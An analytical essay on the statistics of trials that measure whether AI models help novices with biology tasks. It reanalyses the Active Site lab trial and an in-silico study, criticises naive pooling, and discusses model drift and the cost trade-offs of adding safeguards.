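*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, using harmless materials, that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone worked alone and without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

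The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

This study had a strong design, but its main result depends on only nine successes. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size expecting about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, whose forecasts of 12 and 27 percent were also much too high. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had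 only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
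| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but four of the five favour AI. People with AI also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. If the steps were independent comparisons, luck alone would produce a result at least this lopsided only about once in 180,000 times. But the same people attempted all the steps, and most steps were possible only after completing the previous one. A model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI had helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than the count of 21 out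 of 22 suggests.

### Why five tasks are not five trials

The five ratios in the table are correlated, because a careful person tends to do well on several tasks and someone who drops out early probably fails most of them. If chance had put more capable people in the AI group, all five ratios would have risen together. Treating the ratios as separate studies in a common-effect model gives a pooled ratio of 1.11, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.27. That interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for the correlation.

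When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at two of the core tasks. If the same correlation held for every pair of tasks, the interval would widen to between 0.93 and 1.34. Five equally precise tasks would then provide about as much information as two independent ones, by the formula for correlated studies.

The easiest task, measuring liquids, also gets 64 percent of the weight in this average. Since 78 percent of people succeeded at it without AI, the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

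Hong and colleagues avoided both problems by modelling each person's result on each task. Their model has roughly this form:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ + sᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that person i succeeds at task j, aⱼ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's general skill, and xᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others. AI's effect on each task, bⱼ, comes from a bell curve shared by all five tasks, so the model partially pools the effects, as in the eight schools example. Including skill prevents the model from treating one capable person's five successes as five independent pieces of evidence that AI helps.

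The model estimates a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing the core tasks, although the actual success rates gave 0.79. Nine successes provide so little information that the estimate depends largely on results from the individual tasks. For new people attempting a new, "typical" task, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That prediction assumes that the five tasks are a fair sample of the tasks it covers, but they weren't chosen at random. Five tasks also provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the interval depends partly on the prior. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, and they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. The model doesn't appear to account for either.

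The researchers also decided to pool the data after seeing the results. They chose the model by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting, and three alternatives gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so 1.42 is a reasonable summary of the trial. But it should not count as a second finding alongside the main result, because both come from the same 153 people.

### Trials that measured something else

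Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller pilot, in which ten employees with no experience tried a basic task using harmless bacteria. There were some signs that AI helped, but ten people are too few to settle the question. With five people in each group, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not be a statistically significant difference.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, everyone received the most relevant scientific paper in advance, which may have removed much of AI's advantage.

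Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The two measures differ more when success is common. In the Active Site trial, 55 percent of people without AI succeeded at growing cells. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise that to 84 percent, or 1.5 times as many.

In the computer-based study, ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, alternating between working with AI and without it, so hundreds of answers came from very few people. Participants knew when they were using AI, and a few found some of the questions online. The effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

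It is less clear what the effect means for laboratory work. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a person could do well on these tests by copying a model's answer. Laboratory work also requires someone to carry out the advice.

By mid-2026, at least 11 comparisons of people with and without AI on biology tasks had been published. Two studies each provided two of these comparisons because they tested people with different levels of experience. Most of the studies were small, and they had little in common. Some used multiple-choice questions and others had people write plans, and the participants ranged from novices to biologists with doctorates. Some participants used models with weakened safeguards, while others used public versions that refused many requests. Only the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot took place in a physical laboratory.

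### Pooling 1.42 and 4.16

An analyst who wanted a single number for novices could pool the Active Site prediction of 1.42 with the computer-based result of 4.16. On the logarithmic scale their standard errors are about 0.32 and 0.24, which gives them weights of 9.6 and 16.7. The common-effect average is

exp((9.6 × ln 1.42 + 16.7 × ln 4.16) / 26.3) = 2.8

| Method | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
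|---|---|---|
| Common-effect model | 2.8 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| Random-effects model, standard interval | 2.5 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| Random-effects model, Hartung-Knapp interval | 2.5 | 0.003 to 2,300 |

The common-effect model's assumption of a single effect is hard to defend here, because Q is 7.0 and chance alone would average 1. The model estimates that AI nearly triples novices' abilities, with an interval that looks precise but excludes both of the ratios that went into it.

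With only two studies, the Hartung-Knapp interval is again too wide to use. It ranges from AI making success hundreds of times less likely to AI making it thousands of times more likely.

The pooled figure of 2.8 does not estimate any particular effect, and a better formula would not fix that. One of the original figures compares the chances of completing a physical task, and the other compares the odds of answering a question correctly. Converting them to the same measure would narrow the gap somewhat, but they would still describe different outcomes.

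*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, sensibly reports the two results side by side. It suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in participants, task difficulty and time allowed. An experiment could test this explanation by having the same people solve a problem on a computer and then carry out the solution in a laboratory.

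### When the AI changes during the trial

The treatment in the Active Site trial changed as new models became available, unlike the single treatment in the usual example of an uplift trial. Participants started in late June 2025 with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, among others. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in the final days. In the computer-based study, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, though only 11 percent of participants used it.

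If new models come out during a trial and everyone in the AI group gets them on the same day, random assignment still keeps the comparison with the control group fair. However, the result applies to the mixture of models that people used during the trial, not to any one of them.

Unannounced changes to a model are harder to handle. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. One had noticed that a model was refusing more requests than before, even though its name had not changed. Over a three-month study, this practitioner said, "you're comparing apples and oranges." If some participants get the old version and others get the new one, the comparison may become biased. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers throughout a study.

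Trial results also become outdated. Models improve, and people get better at using them. An interviewee from an AI company thought that someone who gained little from AI at first might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The control group changes as well, because ordinary search engines and office software increasingly include AI. If a trial blocks these features, the control group no longer works as people normally do, but if it allows them, both groups use AI and the trial measures only the effect of using somewhat more of it.

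There is already evidence that the Active Site result is out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

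Better advice would probably have helped some participants, but we can't tell from the conversations how many more would have finished. As of early December 2026, no published laboratory trial seems to have measured this with newer models, so the Active Site result is best read as a measure of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025.

This makes pooling trials from different years risky even if they use identical tasks. Suppose three equally precise trials, six months apart, find that AI multiplies success by 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8. Their pooled ratio is about 2.0, which hides the upward trend and was the effect six months before the latest trial. A random-effects model would treat the trend as unexplained variation, producing a wider interval around the same outdated estimate.

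### How far to rely on regular trials

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, argued for running more strong trials in a post for METR. Developers used to rely on biology benchmarks to help rule out danger, because models scored worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, but it is unclear what a high score means in practice, and Righetti thinks researchers need trials to find out.

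Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a rigorous trial. Righetti therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, about twice a year at first. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks were a good guide.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. It also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Much of that work went into designing tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants, so later trials could be faster. Adding another model is fairly cheap once participants are in place.

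Righetti calls a trial at most "first among equals", not a replacement for other evidence. The Active Site trial tested only whether novices could do certain laboratory tasks. It may also have underestimated how much AI could help them, because 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. Teams of experts might benefit in different ways, and they are much harder to recruit and test.

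Paskov and colleagues go further, arguing that no single uplift study can give a definitive answer, however well designed, and that policy should depend on several studies using different methods. They also suggest combining trials with forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it. Two members of their team also worked on the Active Site trial, so this caution comes partly from people who have run such a trial.

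The two positions are compatible, but they leave open how much weight a trial should have against a large collection of benchmarks. A trial is much better evidence than benchmarks about the people and tasks it tested. But using it to interpret the next model's benchmark scores requires assuming how scores relate to human performance, and one trial provides only one data point about that relationship. Several trials with the same tasks would help, which is a good argument for both Righetti's schedule and the shared task libraries that some interviewees proposed.

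Using both trials and benchmarks also gives some protection against errors that studies of the same kind share. Benchmarks that test written knowledge may all overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, while short trials may all understate what people could achieve after months of practice. Agreement between a benchmark and a trial is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among several similar benchmarks.

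### Missing a danger or raising a false alarm

Even a good estimate doesn't determine what to do. Suppose a developer is considering stricter safeguards, which would be worthwhile only if AI at least doubles novices' success on a typical task. If the danger is real and the developer does nothing, the cost is M. If it isn't real and the developer adds the safeguards, the cost is F, which includes blocking legitimate research. With p as the probability that the danger is real, and assuming that the safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them has the lower expected cost when

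p > F / (F + M)

The interval around the Active Site ratio of 1.42 implies roughly a one in seven chance that the true ratio is above 2. If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever that chance is above about 5 percent, so it should add them here even though the trial found no significant effect. If missing the danger would be only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25 percent and the chance is too low to justify the safeguards.

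The mistaken pooled estimate would change this decision. A common-effect ratio of 2.8, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1, implies a 96 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2. That would justify the safeguards even if a false alarm were 20 times as bad as a missed danger.

A conventional significance test sets the balance between these errors without considering how bad each one would be. The Active Site trial's main test allowed at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but it had a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. This might be a reasonable balance for a new drug, where the usual fear is approving something useless. It makes little sense if missing the effect is the worse mistake. Someone who takes "no significant difference" to mean "safe" accepts this balance without noticing.

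M is largely a guess, and a person who makes it large enough can justify any precaution with any evidence. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to both kinds of mistake, by creating false confidence or needless burdens. Stating M and F openly at least lets other people dispute them. M and F should also affect only the decision, not the estimate. An analyst who prefers 4.16 to 1.42 because it is more alarming is choosing a study by its result, and will count the same concern twice, once in the estimate and again in the decision.

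The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, so Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence before releasing a downloadable model. Even for models that a company controls, Righetti wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop and people would be exposed in the meantime.
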